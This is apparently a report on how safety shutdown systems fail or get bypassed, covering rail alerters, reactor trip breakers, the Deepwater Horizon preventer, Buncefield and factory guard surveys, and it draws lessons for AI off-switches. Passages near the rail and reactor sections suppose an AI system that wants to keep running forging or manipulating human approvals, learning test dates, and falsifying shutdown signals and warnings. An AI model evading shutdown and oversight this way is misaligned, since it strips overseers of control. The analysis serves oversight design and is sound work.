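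Early timed devices demanded actions that interrupted the engineer's work, and engineers often tampered with them, according to the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1991). Later alerters accepted ordinary control movements as well as a reset button, so an engineer who was busy driving would seldom hear the alarm. This removed much of the reason to disable the device, but it also made the required action so easy that an engineer could do it without thinking.

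The NTSB reached this view after a collision near Sugar Valley, Georgia. At about 3.13 am on 9 August 1990, a Norfolk Southern freight train ran past a stop signal and hit another train, killing three crew members. The first train's locomotive had a working alerter. The engineer testified that it had gone off about halfway along the siding and that he had reset it.

The NTSB based the rest of its case on distance and time. The event recorder showed no throttle movement in at least the last 2,376 feet before the collision, which took 60 seconds to cover at the train's average speed of 27 mph. The alerter should have activated about 60 seconds after the last throttle movement. Since it hadn't stopped the train, the NTSB reasoned that the engineer must have responded to it.

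He may have done so in his sleep. The NTSB cited an expert, Dr Tepas, who had described how sleeping people can recognise a familiar light or sound and respond by reflex. The alerter's light began to flicker about ten seconds before the alarm sounded, and in a dark cab it was bright enough to see through closed eyelids. Just touching the windscreen wiper switch would have reset the timer.

The evidence for this is weak. The minimum distance leaves barely enough time for the alerter to activate, and the NTSB could not determine whether the engineer had been asleep, distracted or inattentive. But whatever happened that night, if touching the wiper switch is enough to reset an alerter, a reset is poor evidence that anyone is watching the track.

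The NTSB wanted an alerter that required some thought to reset. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the American rail regulator, approved money for a prototype, but the contractor withdrew because it saw no market. Railways were expected to adopt systems that would keep trains apart automatically. In August 1997 the FRA told the NTSB that it would spend nothing more on the idea. The NTSB disagreed, arguing that the automatic systems would not be widespread for the foreseeable future. Its *Safety Recommendation* (1999) repeated the request after an engineer died in a collision near Delia, Kansas. He had probably fallen asleep, and his locomotive had no alerter.

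### A horn that passed for a driver

The same regulator drew its next lesson from a collision at Hoxie, Arkansas, at 2.28 am on 17 August 2014. A southbound Union Pacific freight train passed a stop signal and hit a northbound one head-on. The southbound train's engineer and conductor died, and the two crew members on the northbound train were seriously injured.

American trains must sound two long blasts, a short one and another long one as they approach a public road crossing. On many locomotives the engineer can do this by hand or press a pedal to start a horn sequencer, which repeats the pattern until someone turns it off. Sounding the horn also reset the alerter, which made sense when the engineer sounded every blast by hand. But on this series of 40 locomotives, the manufacturer had wired the sequencer so that each automatic blast reset the alerter too.

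The table follows the timings in the Federal Railroad Administration's *Locomotive Alerters Resetting Without Direct Engineer Action* (2015).

| Time before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 min 53 s | The engineer starts the horn sequencer |
| Next 4 min 6 s | The horn sounds repeatedly; the engineer moves the throttle once; the train passes a warning signal and he doesn't respond |
| 47 s | The engineer turns off the sequencer after a road crossing |
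| 0 s | The trains collide, with the southbound train at 45 mph |

The FRA found that, while the horn was sounding, there were two periods when a properly wired alerter could have sounded an alarm, giving the crew a chance to wake up, and then braked the train. The NTSB estimated that the crew could have received three or more warnings, according to AP's *Automatic horn may be behind fatal Arkansas train crash*.

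The engineer last pressed the pedal 47 seconds before the collision, which suggests that better wiring would not have solved the whole problem. (The FRA's text says 44 seconds, which doesn't match its other figures, but the difference doesn't matter here.) At 45 mph the alerter's cycle lasted 53 seconds, so it could not have acted in that time. The engineer did press the pedal himself, but he had already ignored a warning signal, and the NTSB concluded that he and the conductor had fallen asleep. He may have woken for a moment, or pressed the pedal out of habit while barely conscious. In either case, an alerter would have treated the press as a sign of attention.

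The collision destroyed the event recorder on the leading locomotive, so investigators reconstructed the sequence from a recorder and camera on another locomotive in the same train. The FRA thought both locomotives probably had the same wiring, and its tests of a third locomotive from the series confirmed the fault. It could not rule out that the engineer had also been resetting the alerter himself, and it could not determine whether an alarm would have prevented the collision. The NTSB's *Railroad Accident Report*, however, listed the sequencer as a contributing factor because it had "negated" the alerter, alongside tiredness, untreated sleep problems and the lack of a working automatic train control system. The NTSB found that such a system would have prevented the accident. The FRA had dropped the improved alerter 17 years earlier because it expected that one was coming.

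ISHN's *NTSB to railroad industry automated systems can't replace humans* quotes Christopher Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman, as saying the alerters were "acting from automated events as if they had been human inputs". No part had broken, and nobody had tried to cheat. The locomotives were more than 20 years old. A test of the alerter with the horn silent would have shown it working normally, because the fault appeared only when the alerter and the horn ran together.

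Union Pacific rewired the locomotives. The FRA already had a rule that the horn could reset an alerter only if the engineer moved the handle, but it applied to locomotives that entered service from June 2013, and older ones had until January 2017 to comply.

### A safety control wired to the battery

CN's engineers had blocked their pedals, and the Hinton inquiry recommended replacing pedals with reset safety controls. Another railway, the Montreal, Maine & Atlantic, ran locomotives that had been converted this way. One of them led the train that destroyed the centre of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, on 6 July 2013, killing 47 people.

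The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* describes how the engineer parked a train of 72 oil tank cars on a slope for the night and left the leading locomotive running to supply air to the train's brakes. The locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions required. With no engine running, air slowly leaked from the brakes, and about an hour later the train rolled away towards the town.

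On a fully fail-safe locomotive, switching off the breakers would have cut power to the reset safety control and applied the brakes along the whole train. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada tested three of the train's locomotives and found that the control was wired directly to the battery on all of them, so it stayed powered even when the breakers or the main cut-off switch were off. One of the three still braked when the breakers were off, because a separate overspeed valve lost power. On the leading locomotive, that valve was also wired to the battery, so the brakes did not apply.

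Another weakness in the wiring was that a switch for testing the brakes shared the safety control's connection. If someone had left the switch on by mistake, the control could not have applied the brakes. The three locomotives differed from one another, and none of the changes had documentation.

It is less certain how much correct wiring would have helped. Braking every car would have added a great deal of holding force to a train that depended on seven hand brakes and the locomotives' leaking air brakes. But the cars' air brakes can also leak, so they might not have held until morning. The wiring was also one of many problems that night.

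Two of the other failures at Lac-Mégantic could affect any shutdown mechanism. A train's main air brakes come on when the pressure in a pipe drops, so they should be fail-safe. Here the pressure fell by only about 1 psi a minute, too slowly for the valves to react. The engineer had also tested the hand brakes with the locomotives' air brakes still on, so seven hand brakes seemed to be enough. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary* puts the number needed at between 17 and 26. Data centre staff could make the same mistake by testing one off-switch while another was keeping the machines off.

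### What accident reports leave out

Nobody can calculate a success rate for dead man's and vigilance devices from these investigations, because they don't count the trains the devices have stopped or the drivers they have woken. If a pedal stopped the train in 95 of every 100 driver collapses, accident investigators would see only the other five. A driver who nods off and is woken by the alarm may never tell anyone. The engineer in the Sugar Valley collision testified that he had responded to the alerter earlier in the siding, which is the closest these investigations come to recording a success.

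Two sets of figures don't have this bias. The Canadian inspectors checked the 5,341 locomotives before the Hinton collision, and the Sydney investigators chose the 29 cars at random. Both found that bypassing was common, as surveys of factory machine guards do. These figures show how often people interfered with the devices, but not how well the devices worked the rest of the time.

The investigators still thought the devices were worth having. They repeatedly recommended better ones, and at Hinton and Delia they regretted the lack of a timed device. A reasonable reading is that dead man's and vigilance devices prevent some accidents, but that it is unsafe for a railway to treat them as infallible, as Sydney's railway did.

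### A stand-in for attention

Railways wanted to know whether the driver was paying attention. No instrument in the cab could measure attention, so designers measured things that normally go with it, such as a grip, a foot on a pedal or a recent movement of the controls. Each of these can occur without attention. A weight or a limp leg can press a pedal, a sleeping driver's hand can touch a switch, and a horn can sound by itself.

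Most of the fixes tried to make the response a device required better evidence that the driver was paying attention, but this involved a trade-off. Demanding responses are harder to give by accident, but drivers find them tiresome and look for ways around them, as happened with the pedal and the early timed devices. The later alerters accepted a more convenient response, which gave drivers less reason to cheat but was easier to produce by habit or automation. The NTSB proposed an alerter that would have required thought. Drivers might have looked for ways around it too if it had gone off often, but nobody built it, so this was never tested.

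Even in a well-designed device, the signal used as a stand-in for wakefulness can also become unreliable years later. Sounding the horn was good evidence that the train's engineer was awake until someone automated it. Testers will usually miss such a change because they check whether the device responds correctly to the signal, not whether the signal still shows that the engineer is awake.

Foisy and the NTSB both saw automatic train control as the long-term answer, since it largely avoids the need for a stand-in for the driver's alertness. It compares the train's speed and position with what the signals allow and brakes if the train exceeds those limits, whether the driver is asleep, ill or reckless. The crew also can't block a command from outside the cab as easily as they can block a pedal.

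### How far this applies to human approval of AI

If an AI cluster could keep running only with a person's daily approval, the approval would stand in for a judgement that the system is safe. As with the rail devices, the approval could be given without that judgement. A script could submit it automatically, much as a weight can hold down a dead man's pedal. Even without a script, a person would give about 1,800 approvals in five years, perhaps without ever having a reason to refuse. By then, they might approve the cluster with as little thought as a driver gives to touching a wiper switch.

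Hoxie is the closest parallel, because one press of a pedal there produced several minutes of signals that the alerter counted as separate human actions. In a data centre, one person's approval could start a program that renews thousands of licences a day, and the licensing server might record each renewal as a fresh decision. One remedy, suggested by the FRA's rule, is to count only direct human actions and to check every system that can send the same signal. Operators would have to repeat that check whenever they added software, because even the horn sequencer, a harmless convenience, produced signals that the alerter miscounted.

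Fatigue should matter less for someone who approves a cluster once a day than it did for train crews, though habit might matter more. The collisions at Sugar Valley, Delia and Hoxie all happened between 2 am and 3.15 am, and the crews had to stay alert for hours in a dark cab. Someone approving a cluster can do it in the morning, take an hour over it and consult colleagues.

Adding a second approver would help less than it seems. The freight train at Hinton had a tired crew of three. The conductor, in the caboose at the back, could have applied the emergency brake. He told the inquiry that he had repeatedly tried to radio the engineer but believed the engineer had the train under control. At Waterfall, some guards were reluctant to challenge drivers even about safety. A second approver might similarly assume that the first has read the report.

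The AI case is harder for two reasons. First, the horn sequencer on those locomotives imitated the engineer by accident, whereas an AI system acting to keep itself running might imitate the approver deliberately if it could reach the approver's account. The NTSB's remedy would then be of little use, because a capable model could easily answer a question that a sleeping engineer can't. A physical key in a room with no network connection would be much better at distinguishing a person from a program, but a person can turn a key without thinking, so an operator would need both kinds of check. Second, even with both checks, the system might persuade an attentive person to give approval.

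The other difference is that an engineer who is awake can see a red signal and knows what it means, while an approver may study an AI system's activity carefully and still not know whether it is dangerous. This also limits any equivalent of automatic train control. Equipment could stop a cluster that used more chips or sent more data than its permit allowed, whoever had approved it, because those limits are as definite as a speed limit, but deception has no such limit for equipment to enforce.

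An operator could at least test whether approvers read what they sign by occasionally sending them a false request with an obvious reason to refuse, with safeguards so that approving it had no effect. An approver who let half of such requests through would have only about a 3% chance of refusing five in a row. The false requests would have to look like real ones, and supervisors would have to keep the dates secret. Otherwise, approvers might read carefully only when they expected a test, like the CN engineers who took the weight off the pedal when a supervisor boarded.

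## Nuclear, oil and fuel-storage records of failed shutdown systems

Maintenance drift is gradual loss of function caused by skipped tests, wrong parts, flat batteries or forgotten procedures. Official investigators have traced it in detail at an American nuclear plant, an oil rig and an English fuel depot. American reactor owners have had to report failures for decades, which has let engineers estimate how often a reactor's shutdown system would fail.

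### Two breakers at Salem

In reactors built by Westinghouse, the control rods stay out of the core only while they have electric power. The power passes through two circuit breakers, and if either opens, the rods drop and the nuclear reaction stops. In 1983 each breaker had two coils that could open it. The undervoltage coil kept the breaker closed while current flowed through it, and the automatic protection system opened the breaker by cutting that current. This was fail-safe because a loss of power to the coil would also open the breaker. The shunt trip coil needed current to open the breaker, and only an operator in the control room could activate that coil.

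On 25 February 1983, the water in a steam generator at Unit 1 of the Salem plant in New Jersey fell too low. The protection system sent a shutdown signal, but neither reactor trip breaker opened. The reactor was running at 12% power, and operators shut it down by hand 25 seconds later. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) traced the failure to jammed latches in the breakers' undervoltage devices.

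Both breakers had also failed three days earlier, during a routine startup. Operators had shut the reactor down by hand, and an automatic shutdown signal had arrived as well. The rods dropped, so the investigation focused on why the operators had needed to act. Control-room indications and computer data showed that the breakers had not responded to the automatic signal, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*, but the staff missed this and restarted the plant. The regulator fined the owners $850,000, then its largest fine.

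The NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failure to excessive wear from improper maintenance. Both breakers had the same part and were poorly maintained, so having two gave no protection. Fail-safe design didn't help either, because the latch still held after the protection system cut the current. The operators could shut the reactor down because their switch also powered the shunt trip coil, which was not fail-safe. Testing is a weak check on a worn latch, because the latch may release in a test and jam in the next emergency. Before the plant could restart, the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Related to Plant Restart* examined testing after maintenance and the performance of Salem's managers, as well as the breakers.

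Salem replaced the undervoltage devices and tested the new ones extensively. In July the NRC told all American reactor owners to improve their shutdown systems and general management, in *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983). (An ATWS is a disturbance in which the reactor should shut down automatically but doesn't.) Westinghouse plants also connected the shunt trip coil to the automatic system, so a jammed undervoltage device alone could no longer keep a breaker closed.

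At a meeting recorded by the NRC, W. Kerr questioned how adding a second, different shutdown system would address a failure caused by poor maintenance and management. Later data suggest that maintenance, or the quality of the parts, improved too. The probability of a breaker failing to open automatically was put at about 0.004 in figures up to 1982. *Reliability Study* (Eide, Beck and colleagues, 1998) estimated it at about 0.0003 for 1984 to 1995. The later figure leaves out the shunt trip coil, so the new connection can't explain the improvement.

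### The Deepwater Horizon's dead man's function

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig above it. A blowout preventer, a stack of valves and hydraulic rams for closing the well, sat on the seabed. One ram, the blind shear ram, had blades meant to cut the drill pipe and seal the well. A few minutes after the first explosion, someone on the bridge pressed the emergency button for this ram, but the explosions had probably already cut the rig's connection to the seabed.

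The preventer had an automatic dead man's function for this situation. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 2* (2014) explains that the function activated when the rig's power and communications had failed, the preventer's two control pods had lost contact with each other, and hydraulic pressure from the rig was gone. Each pod contained two computers, and any one of the four was supposed to be able to close the ram alone. But the function wasn't fail-safe, because it needed batteries and a store of pressurised fluid on the seabed.

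Both pods had wiring faults. In the blue pod, the fault had drained the 27-volt battery that powered the valves, so the pod was useless before the accident began. In the yellow pod, one of the two coils in a critical valve was wired backwards. Either coil could open the valve alone, but when both had power, their magnetic fields cancelled and the valve stayed shut.

The investigators concluded that the ram probably closed anyway, because a third fault cancelled the second. A 9-volt battery for one of the yellow pod's computers was dead or too weak in the cold water, so only one coil received its command and the valve opened. Their evidence is good but indirect. After salvage crews recovered the preventer, the yellow pod closed the ram in all three tests. The first closure was delayed, which is consistent with the battery dying during that test, and a later test under a realistic load confirmed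 that the battery had failed. When the investigators reversed the wires in a valve of the same type, the valve stayed shut with both coils powered and opened when one lost power. Their conclusion contradicts earlier published explanations, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board says it cannot rule out some of them.

The ram still didn't seal the well, because the drill pipe had buckled and lay partly outside the blades. It punctured the pipe and let the oil flow again, minutes after the crew had stopped the flow by closing a different ram. Closing that ram had created a pressure difference that probably bent the pipe. Perfect wiring would therefore not have saved the well. Crews also couldn't easily have tested whether the ram would cut the pipe, because shearing a pipe can damage the blades.

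The wiring faults went unnoticed, apparently because nobody had tested the function. Engineering Services' *Deepwater Horizon RBS 8D BOP MUX Control System Report* (2014), a technical study for the Board, found no evidence of a test before or after the preventer went down to the well. No American rule required one. The crew regularly opened and closed the blind shear ram, but they did so through a low-pressure circuit with different valves and electronics. Seven years earlier, a study for the offshore regulator had warned that a fault in such a system would first show up when the system failed in an emergency.

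The faulty valve had probably been rebuilt on the rig. Written procedures from both the manufacturer and the rig's owner, Transocean, required staff to power the two coils together after a rebuild, which would have exposed the reversed wires. Investigators found no record that anyone had done so. Testing one coil at a time would not have revealed the fault, because the valve worked normally when only one coil was powered.

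Even a test of the whole function could have missed most of the faults, because the ram would close as long as one of the four computers worked, and the crew couldn't test them separately with the rig's own controls. Suppose each computer-and-battery pair had an independent 10% chance of being dead. The test would pass 9,999 times in 10,000, but in about a third of those passes at least one of the four pairs would be dead. The owner would still believe there were three working backups, though some or all of them might have failed.

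After the accident, American regulations required a dead man's function on rigs of this type, with a test on the rig and another after installation on the well. As of 2014, neither the regulations nor the industry's standard required testing each computer separately, although the manufacturer's factory procedure did. For each computer, staff cut the power and then the hydraulic pressure, and repeated the test in the opposite order. A computer with the blue pod's fault would have started the emergency sequence too early, revealing the problem.

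A realistic test carries its own risks. In a memo written three weeks after the explosion, BP (2010) pointed out that testing the function underwater meant cutting the preventer's normal power and hydraulics and relying on its batteries. An operator who tested a data centre's off-switch by disconnecting its normal controls would face a similar problem if the backup didn't work.

### A padlock at Buncefield

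Early on 11 December 2005, petrol was flowing through a pipeline into Tank 912 at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England. At 3.05 am the tank's gauge stuck, and the control-room screen kept showing the same level. Three alarms relied on that gauge, so none sounded. A separate switch at the top of the tank should have closed the pipeline valves and sounded a final alarm, but it did neither. Petrol began to overflow at 5.37 am, and the vapour exploded just after 6 am, after more than 250,000 litres had escaped. Over 40 people were injured, and the fire burned for five days.

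The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, an account by Britain's safety and environmental regulators, explains how the switch worked. The tank's floating lid would rise and lift a weight hanging from the switch, moving a magnet and triggering the shutdown. Staff could test the switch without filling the tank by raising a lever on the outside. Afterwards they had to padlock the lever back in the horizontal position.

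The padlock mattered because it kept the lever out of its lower position, which disabled the switch on Tank 912. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had designed the switch to detect either high or low fuel levels. The lower position was for testing the switch in low-level use and had no purpose on Tank 912. Without a padlock, staff could leave the lever there, or it could fall there by itself.

Motherwell Control Systems, which installed and maintained the switch, had left the padlock off. Its staff seem to have thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering. TAV had not explained the padlock's real purpose, and nobody at the depot knew it either. The periodic tests could not reveal the problem, because the switch worked while the technician held the lever up and could stop working as soon as the test ended. Staff could misunderstand AI off-switches in the same way, since many of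 their locks and seals really would be there to prevent tampering.

The depot's gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and sometimes called Motherwell, which never properly identified the cause. Nobody entered the failures in the electronic defect log, and the operations manager didn't know how frequent they were. Staff had no reason to investigate further because each quick repair got the tank back into use.

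Managers tolerated known gaps in the other safeguard too. By early April 2004 they knew that the previous switch on Tank 912 wasn't working, but they kept using the tank and didn't replace the switch until July. Another busy petrol tank had no working switch for at least nine months. The gauge and the switch each became more important when the other was faulty, but nobody looked at the two together. The screen also displayed a red emergency stop button for closing the tank valves, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors didn't know that.

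Work pressure made all this worse. The depot handled four times as much fuel as in the late 1960s, and supervisors worked 12-hour shifts, sometimes seven days in a row. They had little control over two of the three pipelines and believed that slowing those two could lead to a financial penalty. Auditors had checked that a safety management system existed, but not whether staff used it.

After the explosion, TAV added a pin that stopped the lever from going below horizontal. The pin was better than a clearer instruction because the switch no longer depended on every technician knowing what the padlock was for. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* called more broadly for high-integrity systems to keep fuel inside its tanks. Prosecutors charged five companies. The judge said the failings had more to do with slackness,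 inefficiency and complacency than with cost cutting.

### Faults that maintenance adds

At Buncefield, and probably on the Deepwater Horizon, maintenance staff introduced the fault. The standard formula for failure on demand leaves this out. Suppose a fraction q of tests leave the device disabled until the next test. The average probability of failure then becomes roughly:

L × T / 2 + q

With a yearly test, the device in the earlier reliability examples had an average probability of failing on demand of about 0.009. If one test in 100 left it disabled, the average would rise to about 0.019. Monthly tests would reduce the original 0.009 to 0.0007, but the total would still be about 0.011, because testing more often doesn't reduce the chance that a test leaves the device disabled. Only a better procedure, such as having a second person check the switch's position after each test, or a better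 design, such as TAV's pin, can reduce that chance.

Westinghouse reactors had a similar problem with a circuit card that passes the shutdown signal to the breaker. The protection system has two halves, or trains, with one card in each. Maintenance work caused four of the five card failures identified up to 1985. In 1989 maintenance disabled both cards at one plant while the reactor was shut down, and staff found the fault before restarting. In 1991 staff missed a failed card and restarted the reactor. It later shut down successfully during an unplanned trip, and a review afterwards found the failed card.

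Some tests don't reveal an existing fault. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reports that a high-level alarm failed at BP's Texas City refinery before an explosion in 2005. Technicians tested the alarm every six months, usually by pushing its float up with a metal rod. The float had a defect that probably prevented it from working properly in liquid, but the rod could still move it. The manufacturer's method was to raise the liquid level, which would have tested the float as well as the alarm.

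### Twelve years of reactor shutdowns

Eide and colleagues measured how well a carefully maintained system performs by studying the automatic shutdown systems of American Westinghouse reactors from 1984 to 1995. The study was part of a series the NRC commissioned on different makes of reactor. Engineers with plant experience read about 15,000 event reports and judged for each one whether the component had lost its safety function and whether the failure was complete. They didn't count a breaker that opened by itself, because that would have stopped the reactor, or one that was out of adjustment but could still open. When a report was too vague to tell, they counted it as a fraction of a failure.

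The reactors' shutdown system as a whole never failed in 5,107 demands. These were 1,845 unplanned shutdowns and 3,262 tests, based on six tests a year over 543.7 reactor-years.

Having no failures in 5,107 demands doesn't prove that the probability of failure is tiny. The researchers estimated it at about 0.0001, using a statistical method that in effect assumes half a failure. The true probability could be as high as 0.0006, which would still give a 5% chance of no failures in that many demands.

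The study's finer estimate came from a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of component failures that would prevent a shutdown, using measured failure rates for breakers, sensors, circuit cards and other parts. The estimated probability of failure was 0.000022 per demand, or about one failure in 45,000 demands, with a 90% uncertainty range from about 0.000006 to 0.00006. The central estimate is within SIL 4, the strictest of the standard reliability levels. Confirming it from operating experience alone, with 95% confidence, would require about 136,000 demands without a failure, which would take 320 years at the rate of demands in the study.

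Shared causes accounted for about 95% of the estimated failure probability.

| Cause of system failure | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Both signal cards fail together | 46.1% |
| Channel trip units fail together | 11.5% |
| Logic cards fail together | 9.7% |
| Signal processing modules fail together | 7.8% |
| Both breakers fail together | 7.4% |
| Ten or more control rods fail to drop | 5.5% |
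| Other shared causes | about 7% |
| Independent failures only | about 5% |

If shared causes disappeared, the probability of failure would fall to about one in a million.

The largest entry is also one of the least certain. The researchers left the 1989 failure of both cards out of their main calculation because staff had found it before restarting the reactor. With no joint card failures left to count, they based the estimate mainly on the pattern of shared failures in other components. In their estimate, about 3% of a card's failure probability comes from causes that disable both cards. Hauge and colleagues recommended 11 to 20% for the offshore equipment they studied. At 12%, the reactor system's probability of failure would rise to about 0.00005, which is still very low.

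The record also looks better because counting began the year after Salem. The researchers acknowledge that the Salem breaker failures could count as failures of the whole system, but they excluded them because plants had since modified the breakers. That is reasonable for estimating the reliability of the modified system, but the figure then describes a design that had already been modified after its worst known failures. The plants' own estimates of the same probability ranged from about 0.000001 to 0.00018, a factor of 150. The researchers thought the spread came mostly from different assumptions and generic data, rather than real differences between the plants.

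Even so, the evidence of good performance is strong. Independent component failures fell from 81 in 1985 to 38 in 1995, and shared failures fell from 23 in 1986 to five in 1994. Unplanned shutdowns became about 90% less frequent over the period. This was good for safety, but it provided less evidence of how the system performed outside tests.

### What an AI data centre could copy

The testing schedule would be fairly easy to copy. Reactor staff test each train every two months, and they test a breaker's two coils separately so that they notice if either has failed. The reactor can keep running during a test because staff first close a bypass breaker, which carries the current around the breaker under test. The other train stays ready to open both its own breaker and the bypass. The study assumed that testing and maintenance took each train out of service for about two hours every two months,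 or 0.14% of the time. A data centre could build its power switches the same way, though its staff would have to make sure nobody left a bypass closed.

A regulator could also require data centres to report failures. American reactor owners must report when their shutdown system is inoperable and when a shared cause removes the ability to shut down safely. These reports rarely cover single broken parts, so Eide and colleagues took most of their records of such failures from a separate industry database. Idaho National Laboratory now collects and checks the operating data for the NRC, according to St. Germain's *NRC Reactor Operating Experience Data*. Pooling data across reactors is essential because the average reactor in the study had only three or four unplanned shutdowns a year. AI companies might object to sharing such records with competitors, but a regulator could publish totals without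 naming sites.

Chip-level switches could build a test record much faster than reactors. If 20 data centres each ran the monthly licence test on 300 chips, they would complete 136,000 tests in less than two years. These tests would give good estimates of how often random faults occur, but not of how likely it is that every chip shares a design flaw.

The nuclear industry's stable designs would be harder for AI companies to copy. Most of the Westinghouse breakers were one of two models, and engineers spent years finding and correcting their weaknesses. New AI accelerators come out every year or two, and a redesigned off-switch would need a new reliability record. The breakers that supply a building change much more slowly, so failure data from other industries would be more useful for them. A company could also keep the same off-switch circuit across several generations of chips, but any flaw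 in the circuit would then affect all of them.

The NRC had the authority to fine Salem's owners and review their repairs before the plant restarted. An AI regulator would need similar authority to keep a cluster switched off until its owner had repaired and tested the shutdown mechanism. Otherwise the owner could keep operating for months with a safeguard it knew was broken, as Buncefield's managers did.

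A reactor shutdown system has no opponent inside the process it controls, and no rule could reproduce that condition for an AI system. A reactor core can't learn the test dates or send a false signal to the breakers, so the study's failure probability doesn't apply to an AI system that might do either.

The difference also affects how much human operators can help. Eide and colleagues calculated that operators who could shut the reactor down by hand would reduce the probability of failure by about 75%, to 0.0000055. They assumed operators would fail to act 1% of the time if the warning signals appeared in the control room, but 50% of the time if most were missing. An AI system that could suppress or falsify these warnings would put operators in the second situation, or perhaps a worse one, because the readings they could still see might look normal.

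## Surveys and field records of people disabling safeguards

Factory workers often disable safeguards knowingly, unlike the technicians at Buncefield, who disabled a safety switch without realising it. Workers most commonly disable the guards around a machine's moving parts and the interlocks, which are switches that stop the machine when someone opens a guard. The most detailed surveys of this practice come from Germany's accident insurers, which pay for injuries at work and inspect the firms they cover.

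### The German insurers' study

Insurers' inspectors repeatedly reported severe accidents on machines with disabled safeguards. Accident statistics had no code for disabled safeguards, so nobody knew how common the problem was. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues used two questionnaires to investigate it in metalworking firms in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2006).

The first asked 940 people for their general impressions. About 65% were inspectors or safety specialists, and the rest were workshop staff and managers attending training courses. On average, they estimated that workers had disabled just under 37% of the protective devices on machines, permanently or some of the time. The firms' own safety specialists estimated just under a third.

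The 37% figure is an estimate, and nobody had counted the devices. The researchers would have preferred a full count, but it would have meant visiting about 133,000 firms and finding the machines as they normally ran. DGUV's *Manipulationsanreiz von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2011), a guide from the successor to the original insurers' federation, nevertheless calls the figure proven. Even a count might have come out too low, as with the Canadian locomotive pedals, because Apfeld and colleagues' respondents thought that operators could quickly undo over 90% of bypasses.

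For the second questionnaire, inspectors examined 202 machines on which they had noticed a disabled safeguard or staff had pointed one out. Because every machine in the sample had a bypass, it can't show how common bypassing is, and it probably underrepresents bypasses hidden in software. It is much better evidence of how and why people bypass safeguards. A bypass took about 12 minutes on average, and about three-quarters required no specially made or purchased tool. Old machinery was not the main cause, since 58% of the machines dated from 1995 or later and about half carried the CE mark, a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European safety rules. In 19 cases the manufacturer's own service staff had shown the operators how to bypass the safeguard, and in 10 the machine had arrived with the means to do it, such as a code or key.

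People most often bypassed safeguards to save time. In the first questionnaire, 43% of the reasons given concerned saving time, pressure to work faster or raising output. At the 202 machines, about a quarter of respondents said the bypass sped up the work or increased production, and a similar share said it gave a better view of the work. Some operators had little choice, because 30 to 40% of the machines bypassed for automatic running or for setting up offered no safe way to do the job with the safeguard working. In 69% of cases where staff bypassed a safeguard for a particular task, it was still disabled when the machine returned to automatic running.

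Managers often knew that safeguards were being bypassed. Nearly 60% of respondents at these machines, and over 70% of the operators among them, said that the firm tolerated it. About 14% said the firm expected it of them. These figures come from the second questionnaire, which covered only firms where somebody had already disabled a safeguard. Respondents to the first questionnaire, who were describing firms in general, thought that only about a third of firms tolerated bypassing.

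Inspectors also rated the danger from the bypass higher than operators did, with an average of 4.2 compared with 2.5 on a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high). Apfeld and colleagues' explanation is that a person who works at a bypassed machine for months without an injury comes to believe that it is safe. A near miss may frighten people into restoring a disabled machine guard, but the owner of a disabled AI off-switch would get no such warning.

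### Whether people bypass less than they did

DGUV repeated the survey between 2020 and 2022 and reported the results in *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*. It recruited 839 respondents, mostly safety professionals, through trade fairs, seminars, magazines and social media. They estimated that people had disabled safeguards on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10% and temporarily on 17.2%. Most (57.3%) believed the practice had declined over the previous decade, while 18.5% thought it had increased.

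The fall from 37% to 27% may not reflect a real improvement, because the first figure is a share of devices in metalworking and the second is a share of machines in all sectors. In wood and metal firms, the closest match to the earlier study, the newer figure was 39.6% of machines. Suppose that each machine has two safeguards. If 39.6% of machines have at least one disabled, the share of disabled safeguards could be anywhere from 19.8% to 39.6%, depending on whether workers usually disable one or both. The rate in metalworking may therefore have nearly halved since 2006 or stayed about the same. The Swiss accident insurer Suva measured the share of companies instead. It surveyed 300 companies and found disabled protective devices in half of them, according to *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (2020).

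In the newer German survey, 50.7% of respondents knew of a case where a superior knew about a bypass, and 16.9% could say this had never happened. Where managers tolerated bypassing, respondents estimated that 33% of machines were affected, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. They were also more likely to know of an accident caused by a bypass (36.8% compared with 17.9%). These comparisons fit the idea that managers' attitudes matter a great deal, but the same person supplied both answers, and someone who had investigated a bad accident would be more likely to have discovered what the managers knew.

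Injuries caused by bypassing safeguards are harder to count. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool* cites an estimate of more than 10,000 accidents and eight deaths in Germany in 2008. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022), a news item from a French body that follows occupational risks, gives about 10,000 injuries a year, so the figure may be a standing estimate rather than a new count. Apfeld and colleagues report about 677,000 non-fatal machine accidents between 1996 and 2000, which is at least 135,000 a year. If the total was similar in 2008, bypasses caused about 7% of machine accidents at most. The 940 respondents had guessed that bypasses caused nearly a quarter of all accidents at work. Either their guesses were far too high or most cases go unrecorded.

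By any of these figures, people bypass safeguards far more often than they get hurt as a result. That is somewhat reassuring in a factory, where injuries happen one at a time and others can learn from each one, but less so for an off-switch meant for a rare and very large emergency. The share of switches that are disabled when the emergency happens matters more than the number of uneventful years before it.

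### Treating the temptation as a design fault

Punishment was an obvious response, and many respondents wanted more of it. The insurers' engineers concluded instead that people would keep disabling safeguards for as long as they gained by it. The 2011 guide turns this into a method for finding the temptation before anyone acts on it. For each safeguard, the assessor lists every task in the machine's life, from normal production to clearing jams, and asks someone who knows the machine three questions:

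1. Is the task allowed in the operating mode that people would use for it?
2. Can they do it without bypassing the safeguard?
3. If the safeguard weren't there, would the work be faster, easier to see or better in some other way?

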